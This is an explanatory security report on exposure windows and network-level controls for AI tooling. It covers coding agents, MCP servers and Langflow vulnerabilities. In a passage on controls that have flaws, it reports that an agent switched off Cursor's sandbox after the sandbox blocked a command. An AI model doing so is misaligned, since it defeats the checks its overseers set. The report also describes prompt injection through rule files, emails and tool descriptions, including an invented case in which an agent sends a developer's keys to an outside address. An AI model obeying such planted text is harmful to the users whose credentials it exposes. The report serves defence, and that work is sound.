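# Security Practices That Limit Damage from Unpatched Flaws in AI Tooling

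## AI tools, the access they hold and how attackers reach them

AI tooling is software people use to build or run AI applications and agents. An agent is a program in which a language model picks the next action, such as opening a file or running a command, and ordinary software carries it out. An agent needs access to files, accounts and other programs to be useful, and an attacker who takes over the tool gets the same access. Five kinds of tool account for most of the security problems.

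Coding agents such as Claude Code work on software projects from requests in plain language. Claude Code reads the codebase, edits files, runs commands and connects to outside services, according to Anthropic's *Overview* of the product. When a developer asks it to fix a login bug, it searches the project for relevant files, changes several of them and runs the tests, according to another page of Anthropic's documentation. Many developers let such agents approve their own actions. The agent then works with the developer's full permissions and very little supervision, according to the *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a security non-profit.

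An editor extension is an add-on that runs inside a code editor. GitHub Copilot, which suggests and writes code, is a popular one for Microsoft's Visual Studio Code. A component called the extension host runs these add-ons with the same permissions as the editor itself. Any extension, even one that only tidies indentation, can therefore read and write files on the machine, make network requests and start other programs, according to Visual Studio Code's *Extension runtime security*.

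An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024 (*Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, 2024). Anthropic's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* distinguishes servers that run on the user's own device from those that run on the internet. The Filesystem Server, for example, runs locally and lets a chat application read, create, move and search for files. The user lists the folders the server may open, and the application asks for approval before each action. However, the Model Context Protocol project warns in its installation guide that the server runs with the permissions of the user's account. The server itself enforces the folder list, so a defect in the server can remove that restriction.

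An agent framework is software for building and hosting agents and workflows. Langflow, an open-source example, has a visual editor in which users connect boxes into a "flow". Each box is one step, such as a call to a model or a database query. Developers can try a flow on their own machine or, according to Langflow's documentation, run a server that offers flows over the public internet. They can also write their own components in Python. Because Langflow is designed to run code that users supply, abuse is harder to distinguish from normal use than in most web software.

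A model gateway forwards requests to several model providers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and holds the provider keys, which are the secret strings that authorise and bill calls to each company. According to LiteLLM, its gateway puts more than 100 providers behind one address and gives each person or application a "virtual" key with its own budget, while the provider keys stay in the gateway. This keeps the provider keys off laptops, but an intruder who controls the gateway may get all of them at once.

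The access AI tools have depends mostly on where they run. On a developer's machine, they have access to source code, provider keys in settings files, and cloud credentials, which are saved logins that let a program manage a company's servers and storage. They also have the right to run commands. On a server, much of the same material is stored in environment variables, which are named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. A sample configuration in Langflow's *Environment variables* sets the administrator's password this way.

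### Flaws, patches and prompt injection

A flaw, or vulnerability, is a defect that lets someone make software do what its owner did not allow. NVD's *Vulnerabilities* (2022), a page of the US National Vulnerability Database, adds that exploiting the weakness must harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. A disclosed flaw usually gets a CVE identifier, such as CVE-2026-33017. CVE Program's *Terminology* explains that the identifier lets different parties share information about the same vulnerability. NVD links the identifier to particular versions of the software, and scanners compare those versions with what an organisation has installed. A flaw that nobody has reported has no identifier, so a scanner of this type will not find it.

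Makers and researchers also disagree about what counts as a flaw. In December 2025 the security company OX Security reported a finding to Microsoft about MarkItDown MCP, a Microsoft server that converts documents to text. According to OX Security's *MCP Security Alert*, Microsoft replied that the behaviour was "working as designed", that the documentation makes clear the service has no login check, and that by default only programs on the same machine can connect. Whoever is right, users have no patch to wait for, and their safety depends on nobody changing the default address.

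A patch is a change to installed software that corrects a problem or adds a function. According to *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), published by the US standards agency NIST, only a patch or an upgrade removes a flaw completely without also removing features. Firewalls and isolation make a flaw harder to exploit but don't remove it. A patch protects only the copies that have it installed. Every other copy remains unpatched, whether or not a fix exists, and the time it stays exploitable is its exposure window.

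Defenders most fear remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands on someone else's machine over a network. The commands run with the permissions of the program the attacker came in through. In March 2026, Langflow had a flaw of this type that attackers could exploit without logging in.

Prompt injection is text that an AI model reads as data but follows as instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may comply. This is the indirect form, in which the hostile text arrives in a file or web page that the system processes. In the direct form, according to OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, the user's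 own prompt changes the model's behaviour in unintended ways, sometimes without the user meaning it to.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. Web developers can prevent SQL injection by passing the text to the database separately from the command, so the database never treats the text as a command. David C argues that language models offer no such separation. A model receives instructions and data as a single run of text and predicts what comes next, so prompt injection may never go away entirely. The resulting advice is to use ordinary, non-AI rules to limit what the system can do, and to accept that the model will sometimes follow the wrong instructions.

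Patches still matter for the software around the model. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao et al., 2026) describes a flaw in Claude Code, CVE-2025-65099, that let a project's configuration file run code before the developer had seen the dialog asking whether to trust the project. A maker can fix a dialog that appears too late, but no update has yet made a model reliably distinguish a project's notes from its user's instructions.

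### Three ways in

Many AI tools accept network connections so that browsers and other programs can use them, which can also let attackers send them requests. The address a tool listens on determines which machines can try to connect. A tool listening on 127.0.0.1, the loopback address, accepts connections only from the same machine, while one listening on 0.0.0.0 accepts them on every network the machine has joined, unless a firewall blocks them. Langflow listens on 127.0.0.1 by default when run locally, but the example in LiteLLM's *Quick Start* shows the gateway starting on 0.0.0.0.

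Suppose a student installs an agent framework on a rented cloud machine and, to show a friend, opens its port (the numbered channel on which it listens) to the whole internet. A stranger scanning the internet for such tools finds it. If the installed version has a flaw that can be exploited without logging in, the stranger can exploit it with a single request, without the student clicking on anything.

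Attackers can reach an AI tool through the content it reads. Suppose a shop uses an agent to sort customer emails and lets the same agent issue refunds. One email contains a sentence telling the model that this customer's refund is already approved. A firewall won't help, because the shop wants the email to arrive. The attacker also needs very little access. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) ranks attackers by what they can do, and those in the lowest rank can only post content such as a bug report, a code comment or a web page.

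The best measurements for coding agents come from Liu and colleagues. They wrote 314 hostile instructions and placed them in rule files, which are text files of project conventions that coding agents load automatically. They then gave Cursor and GitHub Copilot a normal task on five real codebases and recorded which commands the assistants ran. Between 41% and 84% of the attacks succeeded. These percentages are a poor guide to an attack's odds of success today because the test used 2025 versions of the assistants and models, and it began with the poisoned file already in place. The results do show that text alone can lead an assistant to run commands on a developer's machine.

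Attackers can reach an AI tool through a malicious or hijacked extension or package. An extension here means any add-on that runs inside or beside an AI tool, including editor extensions, plugins, MCP servers, agent kits and agent skills, which are files of instructions that an agent loads for a type of task. A package is a bundle of code that a project downloads from a public registry. Suppose a designer installs a legitimate extension that previews images. Later, a thief steals the publisher's password and releases an update that also copies saved logins, and the designer's editor installs it automatically.

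An attacker who supplies a malicious add-on needs no flaw in the tool, because the owner chooses to install the add-on. Zhao et al. (2025) sorted the attacks a malicious MCP server can carry out into 12 categories, with consequences that include control of the whole machine. Agent skills are a newer market. Liu and colleagues cite a scan of 3,984 skills in public registries by the security company Snyk, which found critical security issues in 13.4% of them, though not all of these issues were deliberately malicious. In a variant peculiar to AI, coding assistants sometimes recommend packages that do not exist, and OWASP warns that attackers watch for these invented names and register malicious packages under them.

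Attackers can combine these routes. For example, a hostile publisher can put a prompt injection in an MCP server's tool descriptions, which the agent reads.

### One laptop and one server

The two cases below are invented, though their steps follow what researchers have recorded.

Ines is a software developer whose laptop holds her company's source code, a provider key in a settings file, and the saved login for the company's cloud account. She has set her coding agent to approve its own commands because she got tired of confirming each one. She downloads an open-source library and asks the agent why the library's tests fail. Somebody has added a paragraph to the library's rule file that presents a "diagnostic" step as a project requirement. The agent carries out the step by searching her home folder, finding the key and the cloud login, and sending both to an outside address, and then correctly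 explains why the tests fail.

In tests by Liu and colleagues, assistants given hostile instructions searched for cloud credentials. One started by searching the entire disk and, when that proved slow, narrowed the search to the home folder without being told to. An attacker therefore does not need to know how the victim's machine is laid out.

The support team at the same company runs an agent framework on a cloud machine. Its flows answer customers' questions, so its environment variables hold two provider keys and the password to the customer database. In spring, someone opened the port to the whole internet so a contractor could have access for a weekend, and nobody closed it. In autumn, a researcher publishes a flaw that allows remote code execution without a login, and a stranger uses it before the team has read the notice. The stranger's first useful command prints the environment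 variables. After that, the stranger hardly needs the server, because the database password and provider keys work without it. The team installs the patch on Monday, but the stolen keys still work.

Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) describes much the same sequence in March 2026 on decoy Langflow servers that the security company had set up to attract attackers. One intruder's check showed that the commands ran under an ordinary account, not as administrator. Using an ordinary account is good practice, but any program can still read the environment variables of its own process.

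The company could have limited the damage at five points. Only updating depends on somebody having found the flaw first.

| Point | Ines's laptop | The support team's server |
|---|---|---|
| Reach: who can connect | No help. The agent opened the hostile file itself. | With the port open only to the company's network, the stranger's request never arrives. |
| Confinement: what the tool can touch and contact | An agent that can open only the project folder finds no cloud login. One that can contact only approved addresses has nowhere to send it. | Blocking unneeded outbound connections makes it harder to carry data off or fetch further malware. |
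| Extensions: what the owner adds | Helps only if Ines also checks instruction files that arrive inside a project. | No help. The flaw was in the framework's own code. |
| Updates: which version runs | Little help. The agent worked as its maker intended, with approvals off. | A patch closes the hole if the team installs it before the request comes. |
| Keys: what a thief can use | A key in a secret store (a service that releases secrets under access rules) is not lying in a settings file. | A low spending cap shrinks the bill, and replacing the keys and the password ends the stranger's access. |

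The two machines are also less separate than they appear in the table. If Ines's cloud login can administer the support team's server, an attacker who has that login can reopen the port even after the team has closed it with a firewall rule.

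## How long a flaw stays open, and why limits that need no patch matter

An AI tool's exposure window opens when the owner installs a flawed version, often long before anyone finds the flaw. It closes when the owner installs a corrected version or removes the tool. An advisory, the public notice that describes the flaw, comes in between, and from then on both attackers and defenders know where to look.

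Owners often can't fix a flaw when they want to. The maker may not know about the flaw, or may have no fix when it becomes public. It may have released a fix that the owner has not installed, or released one without announcing it. It may regard the behaviour as intended, or it may have stopped maintaining the tool. There are recent examples of all six cases in AI tooling.

### Flaws with no fix to install

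In May 2026, researchers at AIR found the same flaw in the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. The flaw let a hostile publisher change a plugin's code after review, even if the developer had pinned the plugin, meaning locked it to the reviewed version. AIR told the makers the following month, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026). Until then, developers who had pinned every plugin had no way to know that the pins could fail.

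Attackers sometimes find flaws first. Sysdig cites figures from the Zero Day Clock, a project that tracks how fast attackers exploit disclosed flaws, showing that by 2023, 80% of public exploits had appeared before the official advisory.

Publishing a flaw doesn't always lead to a fix either. In July and August 2025, OX Security reported flaws in three popular editor extensions, Live Server, Markdown Preview Enhanced and Code Runner, which also run in the AI editors Cursor and Windsurf. When the flaws became public in February 2026, the maintainers had not replied and all three remained unpatched, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Flaws in Popular IDE Extensions Allow Data Exfiltration*. Live Server alone had more than 72 million downloads. Attackers can exploit its flaw only if a developer opens a hostile link while the extension is running, so switching it off when it isn't needed protects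 developers even without a patch.

### Langflow: 20 hours and 232 days

The advisory for CVE-2026-33017 appeared on GitHub at 20:05 UTC on 17 March 2026. The flaw was in a Langflow feature that let visitors build public flows without logging in. The feature ran Python code from visitors without a sandbox. Sysdig's decoy servers recorded the first attack at 16:04 the next day, about 20 hours later. Nobody had published working exploit code, but the advisory described the defect precisely enough for attackers to write their own.

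Over 48 hours, Sysdig saw attacks from six IP addresses, four of which probably belonged to a single operator. The earliest requests only checked whether the flaw worked. About 25 hours after the advisory, one intruder printed a server's environment variables, searched for databases and settings files, and copied the secrets in the settings files. On a working Langflow server, these secrets would typically include database logins, cloud credentials and provider keys. Another intruder tried to download more malware from a machine prepared in advance.

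Decoys show what attackers try, but not how many real servers they enter. Attackers may also have reached real servers before the decoys, so 20 hours is an upper limit on their delay. Sysdig sells software that detects attacks in progress, so it has a commercial interest in showing that patching is too slow, but its timestamps are hard to dispute. It puts the median time organisations take to deploy a patch at about 20 days.

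Even a team that patched quickly had an awkward choice, because BeyondMachines' *Critical Langflow RCE Vulnerability CVE-2026-33017 Exploited Within Hours* advised installing 1.9.0.dev8, a development build. It also advised restricting access and replacing all keys in any case. AhnLab's *Langflow Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-33017)* lists 1.8.1 and earlier as affected and 1.9.0 as fixed.

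CVE-2026-0768 took far longer to attract attackers. It became public on 9 January 2026, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2026). Paganini (2026), in *Hackers Target Langflow in CVE-2026-0768 Attacks*, explains that the defect was in the code validator of Langflow's component editor and let strangers run Python code without logging in. The code ran as root, the account with full control of the machine. According to a 24 January assessment in GCVE's entry, no exploitation had been found, but attackers could automate it. The first recorded exploitation came on 29 August, 232 days after publication.

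On 1 September, Arghire (2026) reported the attacks in *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability*. By then decoy systems had logged 360 attempts from roughly 20 addresses in six countries, according to Holm Security's *Cybercriminals are hijacking Langflow servers for cloud keys*. According to the security company Indusface, intruders took application secrets, cloud keys, source code and SSH keys, which give access to other servers. They then tried to reach more machines and keep their access.

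It is still unclear which release, if any, closed this flaw. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Langflow* (2026) listed no patch in January or after an update in February. Holm Security reports that the Zero Day Initiative, a vulnerability-reporting programme, confirmed the flaw in every release up to 1.4.2, and that no source identifies a fixed release. Langflow had reached 1.8.1 by March, so a current copy is well past the confirmed range but not necessarily safe. Indusface recommends taking the server off the internet before checking the maker's guidance.

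Other Langflow flaws overlapped with these. The maker fixed CVE-2025-34291 in December 2025, and on 29 May 2026 the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore warned in *Critical Vulnerability in Langflow* (2026) that attackers were exploiting it. The victims had gone months without installing the available fix. Attackers are also reportedly exploiting a later flaw, CVE-2026-9198, which affects versions 1.0.0 through 1.10.0, according to the agency's *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS*. A team that had promptly moved to 1.9.0 to fix the March flaw was therefore running a version with another one. An IBM bulletin on further flaws covers all versions up to 1.11.2 and recommends 1.11.3.

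A firewall rule that kept outsiders off the server in March would also have kept them from exploiting CVE-2026-0768 and CVE-2026-9198, with no change to the rule. It would have done less against CVE-2025-34291, an origin validation error, in which software fails to check which website a request comes from. An employee's browser, already inside the firewall, can carry a request from another website.

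### A fix that nobody announced

OpenCode is an open-source coding agent made by Anomaly. In versions 1.0.137 to 1.18.32 on Windows, a hostile remote MCP server could run code on a developer's machine while OpenCode was logging in to the server. Pillar Security reported this privately at the end of August 2026. A month later Anomaly confirmed receiving the report but said malicious MCP servers were "outside their threat model", meaning the attacks it commits to defend against. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anomaly nonetheless fixed the flaw on 28 September, in version 1.18.33, without a CVE or an advisory.

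Pillar published its findings on 19 October, three weeks after a fix became available. Until then, users had no particular reason to hurry to update, and without a CVE, scanners couldn't alert them to the flaw.

OpenCode had done something similar before. On 17 November 2025, a researcher emailed its maintainers about a server with no login that OpenCode started automatically and any website could use to run commands. The researcher received no reply, according to the advisory text in Endor Labs' *OpenCode's Unauthenticated HTTP Server Allows Arbitrary Command Execution*. Vladimir Panteleev, who found the flaw, later said the maintainers had patched it quietly, according to Security.NL's *Lek in OpenCode laat websites willekeurige code op systeem gebruikers uitvoeren*. That flaw did at least receive an identifier, CVE-2026-22812.

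Releasing a fix without announcing it avoids giving attackers everything they need, as the Langflow advisory did. But OpenCode's source code is public, so anyone who compares two releases can see what changed. Silence helps users who install every update anyway, but hurts organisations that use scanner reports to decide what to install first. A team that let OpenCode connect only to an allowlist of approved MCP servers would have avoided the danger without knowing about the flaw, provided none of those servers became malicious.

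### Reports that makers decline, and tools they drop

OX Security also reported that Anthropic's official software kits for MCP, in four programming languages, allowed remote code execution in programs built with them. Like Microsoft, Anthropic said the reported behaviour was intended, calling it "expected", and declined to change the protocol, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*. The disagreement is about who should check the configuration that a program passes to the kit. If the behaviour is expected, every developer who uses the kit must do the checking, and some will forget. OX Security says it has made more than 30 disclosures to get individual projects patched, while the cause remains in the protocol.

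Forever Security ran into the same disagreement in October 2026, over the browsers built into AI coding tools. An ordinary browser treats every page as hostile, so it doesn't let a page run commands or one local file read the others, and it controls the address bar itself. Makers of coding tools had relaxed these rules so that the AI could preview a project or read a tab. Forever found a broken rule in each of the five products it tested, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*.

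In Codex, Visual Studio Code and Claude Desktop, a developer who clicked a link to a file in a hostile project could expose the rest of the disk. Claude Desktop and Visual Studio Code restricted local pages to the project folder, but the check missed background scripts that those pages started. Codex had no folder check. In Forever's test, the page collected SSH keys, settings files and developer tokens. If the operating system had limited what the whole application could read, most of that data would have stayed out of reach, whichever check failed.

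Anthropic and Microsoft both declined Forever's reports, pointing to Workspace Trust, the prompt that asks whether the developer trusts a project folder. Forever's Gal Weizman replied that refusing trust makes the tools unusable, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'". If everyone accepts the prompt, it filters out very little. Anthropic's position also shifted quickly. It declined Forever's report, filed on 23 July, but accepted one that Noma Security filed a day later.

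The responses left users of the five products in quite different positions:

| Product | What Forever found | Status on 29 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | A web page could get the agent to run a command after one keypress | Fixed 1 October |
| GitHub Copilot | A page could display a false address | Fixed 13 October, in 1.1.29 |
| Claude Desktop | A local file could read the rest of the disk | Closed |
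| Visual Studio Code | A local file could read the rest of the disk | Open; Microsoft declined the report |
| Codex | A local file could read the rest of the disk | Open; OpenAI had not replied since 27 July |

Some tools will never get a fix. Anthropic's Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI's Codex 0.146.0 fixed the pinning flaw that AIR found, but Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot by 18 September. Google deprecated Gemini CLI instead of patching it, so existing copies stay exposed indefinitely. Users of retired MCP servers are in much the same position.

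### Estimating the loss

A simple formula shows how the length of the window compares with the other things an owner can change:

expected loss = (1 − e^(−rW)) × H

Here r is the average number of successful attacks per day by anyone able to reach the tool, W is the window in days, and H is the harm from a compromise. The formula assumes that attacks arrive at random, independently and at a steady rate. If the window is divided into n short slices, the chance of getting through one slice unharmed is about 1 − rW/n, and the chance of getting through all of them is about (1 − rW/n)^n. As n grows, this approaches e^(−rW), so the chance of at least one successful attack is 1 − e^(−rW). The formula counts H once because it assumes that the first successful attack does all the harm.

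The numbers below are invented. They are for a server on the open internet, where one attack succeeds every two days on average. Compromising the server would cause $50,000 in damage.

| What the owner does | r | W | H | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches after two weeks | 0.5 | 14 | $50,000 | about $49,950 |
| Patches after one week | 0.5 | 7 | $50,000 | about $48,500 |
| Patches after two days | 0.5 | 2 | $50,000 | about $31,600 |
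| Closes the port to strangers, patches after two weeks | 0.005 | 14 | $50,000 | about $3,380 |
| Also limits the harm | 0.005 | 14 | $500 | about $34 |

Halving the patching time from two weeks to one saves only 3%, because an intruder is still almost certain to arrive within a week. To do as well by patching alone as by closing the port, the team would have to finish in 0.14 days, or about 3.4 hours. Patching speed makes a large difference only when r is low or the team is extremely fast.

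Closing the port slows the growth of the expected loss but doesn't stop it. At r = 0.005, the expected loss reaches $31,600 after 200 days, the same as after two days on the open internet. The window for a deprecated tool has no end date, so its owner should use the extra time to replace it.

The model is too simple, partly because real rates are far from steady. CVE-2026-0768 had no recorded exploitation for 232 days, then hundreds of attempts within days. A two-week window in February therefore carried a very different risk from one in September, and nobody could have predicted in February when the change would come. The decoy reports also can't be used to read r directly, because the number of attempts on a single server depends on how many decoys the researchers ran.

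Controls also tend to fail together. If there is a 5% chance that the port is open after all, and an independent 5% chance that the limit on harm isn't working, the expected loss is about $340. If there is instead a 5% chance that a single mistake disables both, the expected loss is about $2,530. A stolen cloud login like Ines's would disable both if it could also raise a key's spending cap.

The drop in H from $50,000 to $500 is the most optimistic assumption in the table. A spending cap limits the bill a thief can run up on a provider key, but it doesn't reduce the harm from customer records the thief has copied. If $20,000 of the harm came from stolen records, a cap that cut the rest to $500 would leave H at $20,500, and the figure in the last row would be about $1,390.

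### The argument for limits that need no patch

The case for controls that work without knowledge of the flaw rests on four premises.

1. An AI tool will, for much of its working life, contain an exploitable flaw that its owner has not removed.
2. Attackers will sometimes act before the owner can.
3. Some controls reduce r or H whatever the flaw is, because they act on things most attacks need, such as a connection, a way to send data out, or a secret worth stealing.
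4. These controls cost less than the losses they prevent.

If all four hold, the owner should put the controls in place before hearing of any flaw, and keep patching as well.

Langflow's record is strong evidence that, at least for that tool, flaws often go unremoved and attackers can be quicker than owners. It is probably an extreme case, since it runs code that users supply and people often put it on the internet. A coding agent that accepts no network connections will have a much lower r from strangers. Flaws also matter beyond Langflow. The law firm Mishcon de Reya cites Verizon's annual breach report, in which attackers got in by exploiting vulnerabilities in 31% of breaches, up from 20% the year before. Most breaches therefore began some other way, and limits on keys and access help with many of those too.

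The third premise holds for particular controls against particular routes. For example, closing a port does not change r for hostile files and pages that the developer opens, which is the route Forever's attacks took.

Controls also have flaws, and many were found in 2026. Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets* reports that Noma's researchers bypassed all three layers of defence around Claude Code Desktop's preview pane, then bypassed Anthropic's first fix before version 1.30096.1 closed the hole. It also mentions a researcher who accused Anthropic of quietly fixing two flaws in Claude Code's network sandbox. Docker Sandboxes, a product for isolating agents, had a flaw too. When Cursor's sandbox blocked a command in Forever's test, the agent turned the sandbox off and tried again, though the hostile page had not told it to.

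This objection is a serious one. Suppose a server is under constant attack and a control stops nine in ten attacks that would otherwise succeed. That lowers r from 0.5 to 0.05, but the model's expected loss over two weeks is still about $25,200, half of what it would be without the control.

A control is more useful if a flaw in the tool doesn't also defeat it. Langflow had a check meant to allow certain changes only from the same machine, but IBM's bulletin describes how a logged-in attacker could get past it with a false network header. A firewall that drops the connection before it reaches Langflow doesn't depend on Langflow reading the header correctly. A sandbox that the agent cannot switch off is also independent of the tool. An attacker then needs one flaw in the tool and another in the control, which makes an attack harder but not impossible, and the owner has two things to patch.

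The other serious objection is effort. Somebody has to write the firewall rule, let the contractor through it and fix whatever it breaks. If that takes ten hours at $100 an hour, it costs $1,000. On the invented figures, closing the port saves about $46,600 over one two-week window, so the work pays for itself if the chance of such a window in a year is more than about 2%. An internet-facing Langflow server in 2026 easily met that condition. For a tool that listens only on the loopback address, the same ten hours would bring almost no benefit.

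Controls that interrupt people have a drawback beyond setup time. As Weizman's remark about the trust prompt describes, users who meet a safeguard many times a day learn to click through it, so it annoys them without protecting the owner. Limits that work in the background, such as a closed port or a capped key, are less likely to fail this way. Patching carries risks too. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, notes that a rush to patch flaws found by AI appears to have contributed to recent outages.

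### What the UK's cyber agency has seen

*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a blog post published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on 24 November 2026, reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026). The attackers were using agent software written for security testing, often with cheap open models. According to the post, "nearly everything the NCSC has seen can be prevented" by best practice, modern approaches such as zero trust (which checks every request instead of trusting the internal network) and diligent technical controls.

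The NCSC handles serious incidents across a whole country, so its judgement carries weight, but the claim is hard to test. The published accounts don't give the number of AI-assisted incidents or compare organisations that followed the advice with those that didn't. "Best practice" is also so broad that, after almost any break-in, an investigator can find some part of it that the victim neglected.

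The NCSC can only judge attacks it has seen. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that current tools are noisy and easy to detect, but that the NCSC warned future ones may be stealthier. Stealthier attacks are more likely to be missing from the agency's sample.

Reports also differ on what the attackers exploited. Johnson describes known weaknesses that organisations should have patched sooner. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* says the attackers used leaked or default passwords, weak interfaces and configuration mistakes, rather than novel or known vulnerabilities. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, which relays TechCrunch, agrees. If the latter two are right, the statement is good evidence for closing ports and protecting keys, but provides little evidence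 of how well those measures work against an unpatched flaw.

One point in the agency's eight-point plan is about finding and fixing vulnerabilities and misconfigurations. Most of the others are measures that need no patch, such as taking services off the public internet, limiting the rate of requests and planting decoy credentials that raise an alarm when someone uses them.

In the year to August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks, 337 of which needed its support. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began with phishing, misuse of a valid account, or an attack on a public-facing application or remote service, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. That year ended just before the rise the agency reported in November, so the figures can't show how many of the new attacks good practice would have stopped.

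## Limiting who can connect to agent servers

The NCSC's advice to take services off the public internet is about reachability, meaning whether a given party can send traffic to a tool. People often confuse it with authentication and authorisation. Authentication establishes who is making a request, usually with a password, a key or a login at another company. Authorisation determines what that person may do.

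Suppose the support team from the earlier example sets up its agent framework again, more carefully. A firewall now blocks strangers' computers from connecting to the server. Employees' laptops can connect, but the framework requires employees to log in, and then lets them run the flow that answers customers but not edit it. Of these controls, only the firewall acts before any of the framework's code runs.

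Before it can ask for a password, a tool must accept a connection, read the request and identify which feature the request is for. Anyone who can connect can exploit a mistake in that code, with or without an account. Some features also skip the password on purpose, including the Langflow one that attackers exploited in March. Aviral Srivastava, who found that flaw, said that requiring a login there would break public flows, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw CVE-2026-33017 Triggers Attacks within 20 Hours of Disclosure* (2026). A firewall could have kept strangers from reaching that feature, but it would also have kept the public from using the flows.

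Blocking outside connections to a server does not stop people with accounts from exploiting authorisation flaws. According to IBM's August 2026 bulletin *Langflow is affected by multiple authentication bypass, path traversal*, some outdated Langflow features did not check who owned a flow, so any user with an account could run other users' private flows.

### How a request gets to the tool

Up to five layers can stand between the internet and a tool, and each refuses something different.

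The innermost layer of protection is the address the tool listens on. If it listens only on the loopback address, other machines can't connect, but any program on the same machine still can. Some MCP servers use stdio instead of a network address. The AI application starts the server and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output, so nobody can connect to the server over a network.

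Many people run agent frameworks in a container, which gives a program its own files and network. Inside a container, the loopback address belongs to the container, so the tool usually has to listen on 0.0.0.0 for anything outside to connect. Who can connect then depends largely on the published port, which links a port on the host machine to one in the container. Docker publishes the port on all of the host's addresses unless the owner names one. On Linux, Docker also writes its own firewall rules, which can admit traffic to a published port even when a firewall on the same machine, such as ufw, seems to block it.

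A firewall checks each connection against rules about addresses and ports, and drops whatever the rules don't allow. It doesn't identify who is sending the traffic, so allowing the address of a contractor's shared office lets in everyone in that office. A firewall run by the cloud provider, outside the machine, keeps working even if Docker or an intruder changes the rules on the machine itself.

A reverse proxy is a program that receives requests on a tool's behalf and forwards them. An ordinary one mainly handles encryption and directs traffic for several tools, and it refuses very few requests. An authenticating proxy forwards a request only after the sender has logged in. Neither kind protects the tool if outsiders can bypass it. ClawKit, a third-party guide to an agent program, warns about setups in which the owner has also published the tool's port, which lets outsiders connect to it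 directly.

The outermost layer is a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted network that devices join by proving their identity. If the tool accepts connections only from the VPN's addresses, devices that have not joined cannot reach it.

Suppose the support team uses all five layers. An employee's laptop joins the VPN and sends a request to the proxy's port. The cloud firewall allows the request because it comes from a VPN address. The proxy requires the employee to log in, then forwards the request over the loopback address to the published port, and Docker passes it to the framework. The firewall blocks a stranger's request. If somebody deletes the firewall rule by mistake, the proxy still requires the stranger to log in. If somebody republishes the framework's port on every address, the firewall still blocks the stranger. A stranger can reach the framework only if both mistakes are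 in place at the same time.

Few teams use every layer. These are the four common arrangements:

| Where the server is | Who can send it a request | What a stranger needs to exploit a flaw in it |
|---|---|---|
| On the public internet, with no login | Anyone | Often no flaw at all, because the stranger can simply use the tool |
| On the public internet, with the tool's own login | Anyone | A flaw in the login or in code that runs before it, or a password |
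| Behind a VPN or an authenticating proxy | People with an account or a device that has joined | A member's account or device, or a flaw in the VPN or proxy |
| On the loopback address | Programs on the same machine | A foothold on that machine, or a web page open in its browser |

### Langflow's login

On 28 October 2026, IBM, which receives Langflow's vulnerability reports, published a bulletin announcing CVE-2026-93680, an authentication flaw that lets someone with no account bypass Langflow's security restrictions. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) reports that IBM listed versions 1.0.0 to 1.12.8 as affected. IBM offered no workaround, and the only fix was version 1.13.0. The same bulletin described CVE-2026-110186, which lets an unauthenticated attacker run code on the server. IBM rated the severity of both flaws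 9.8 out of 10.

Langflow's automatic login setting makes every visitor an administrator without asking for a password. It was on by default in version 1.12.8, although a description in the code warns that it "bypasses authentication and should only be used in development environments". A public module for Metasploit, a security-testing toolkit, connects to a Langflow server without credentials and lists the server's tools. The module's author tested it on a server with automatic login on, and lists versions 1.5.0 to 1.11.4 as affected, a narrower range than IBM's.

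*MCP as the New Attack Surface*, a blog post (Trent, 2026), describes CVE-2026-93680 as an incomplete fix of automatic login, which suggests that turning off automatic login would have been enough. The Hacker News reports that IBM described one of the bulletin's four flaws this way, but doesn't identify the flaw. It also reports that the bulletin doesn't say whether servers with automatic login turned off are vulnerable. Owners who had turned it off therefore couldn't know whether they needed to patch urgently. Those whose servers accepted connections only from the company's VPN had much less reason to worry. As of 30 October, neither critical flaw was in the US cybersecurity agency's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, though six other Langflow flaws were.

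IBM had announced at least three other ways to bypass Langflow's login since July. They appear in IBM's *Unauthenticated Superuser Token Issuance via Auto-Login Endpoint* (2026), its *Langflow is affected by security vulnerabilities in Model Context Protocol features*, and its August bulletin on private flows.

| Announced in 2026 | Flaw | How the login failed | Affected versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
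| 2 July | CVE-2026-9103 | Automatic login gave anyone who could connect an administrator's token, valid for 365 days | 1.0.0–1.10.0 | 1.10.1 |
| 31 July | CVE-2026-8446 | An MCP feature skipped the login for projects that were supposed to require one | 1.0.0–1.10.3 | 1.11.0 |
| 21 August | CVE-2026-18891 | Under a default setting, an MCP feature treated callers without credentials as the administrator | 1.0.0–1.11.1 | 1.11.2 |
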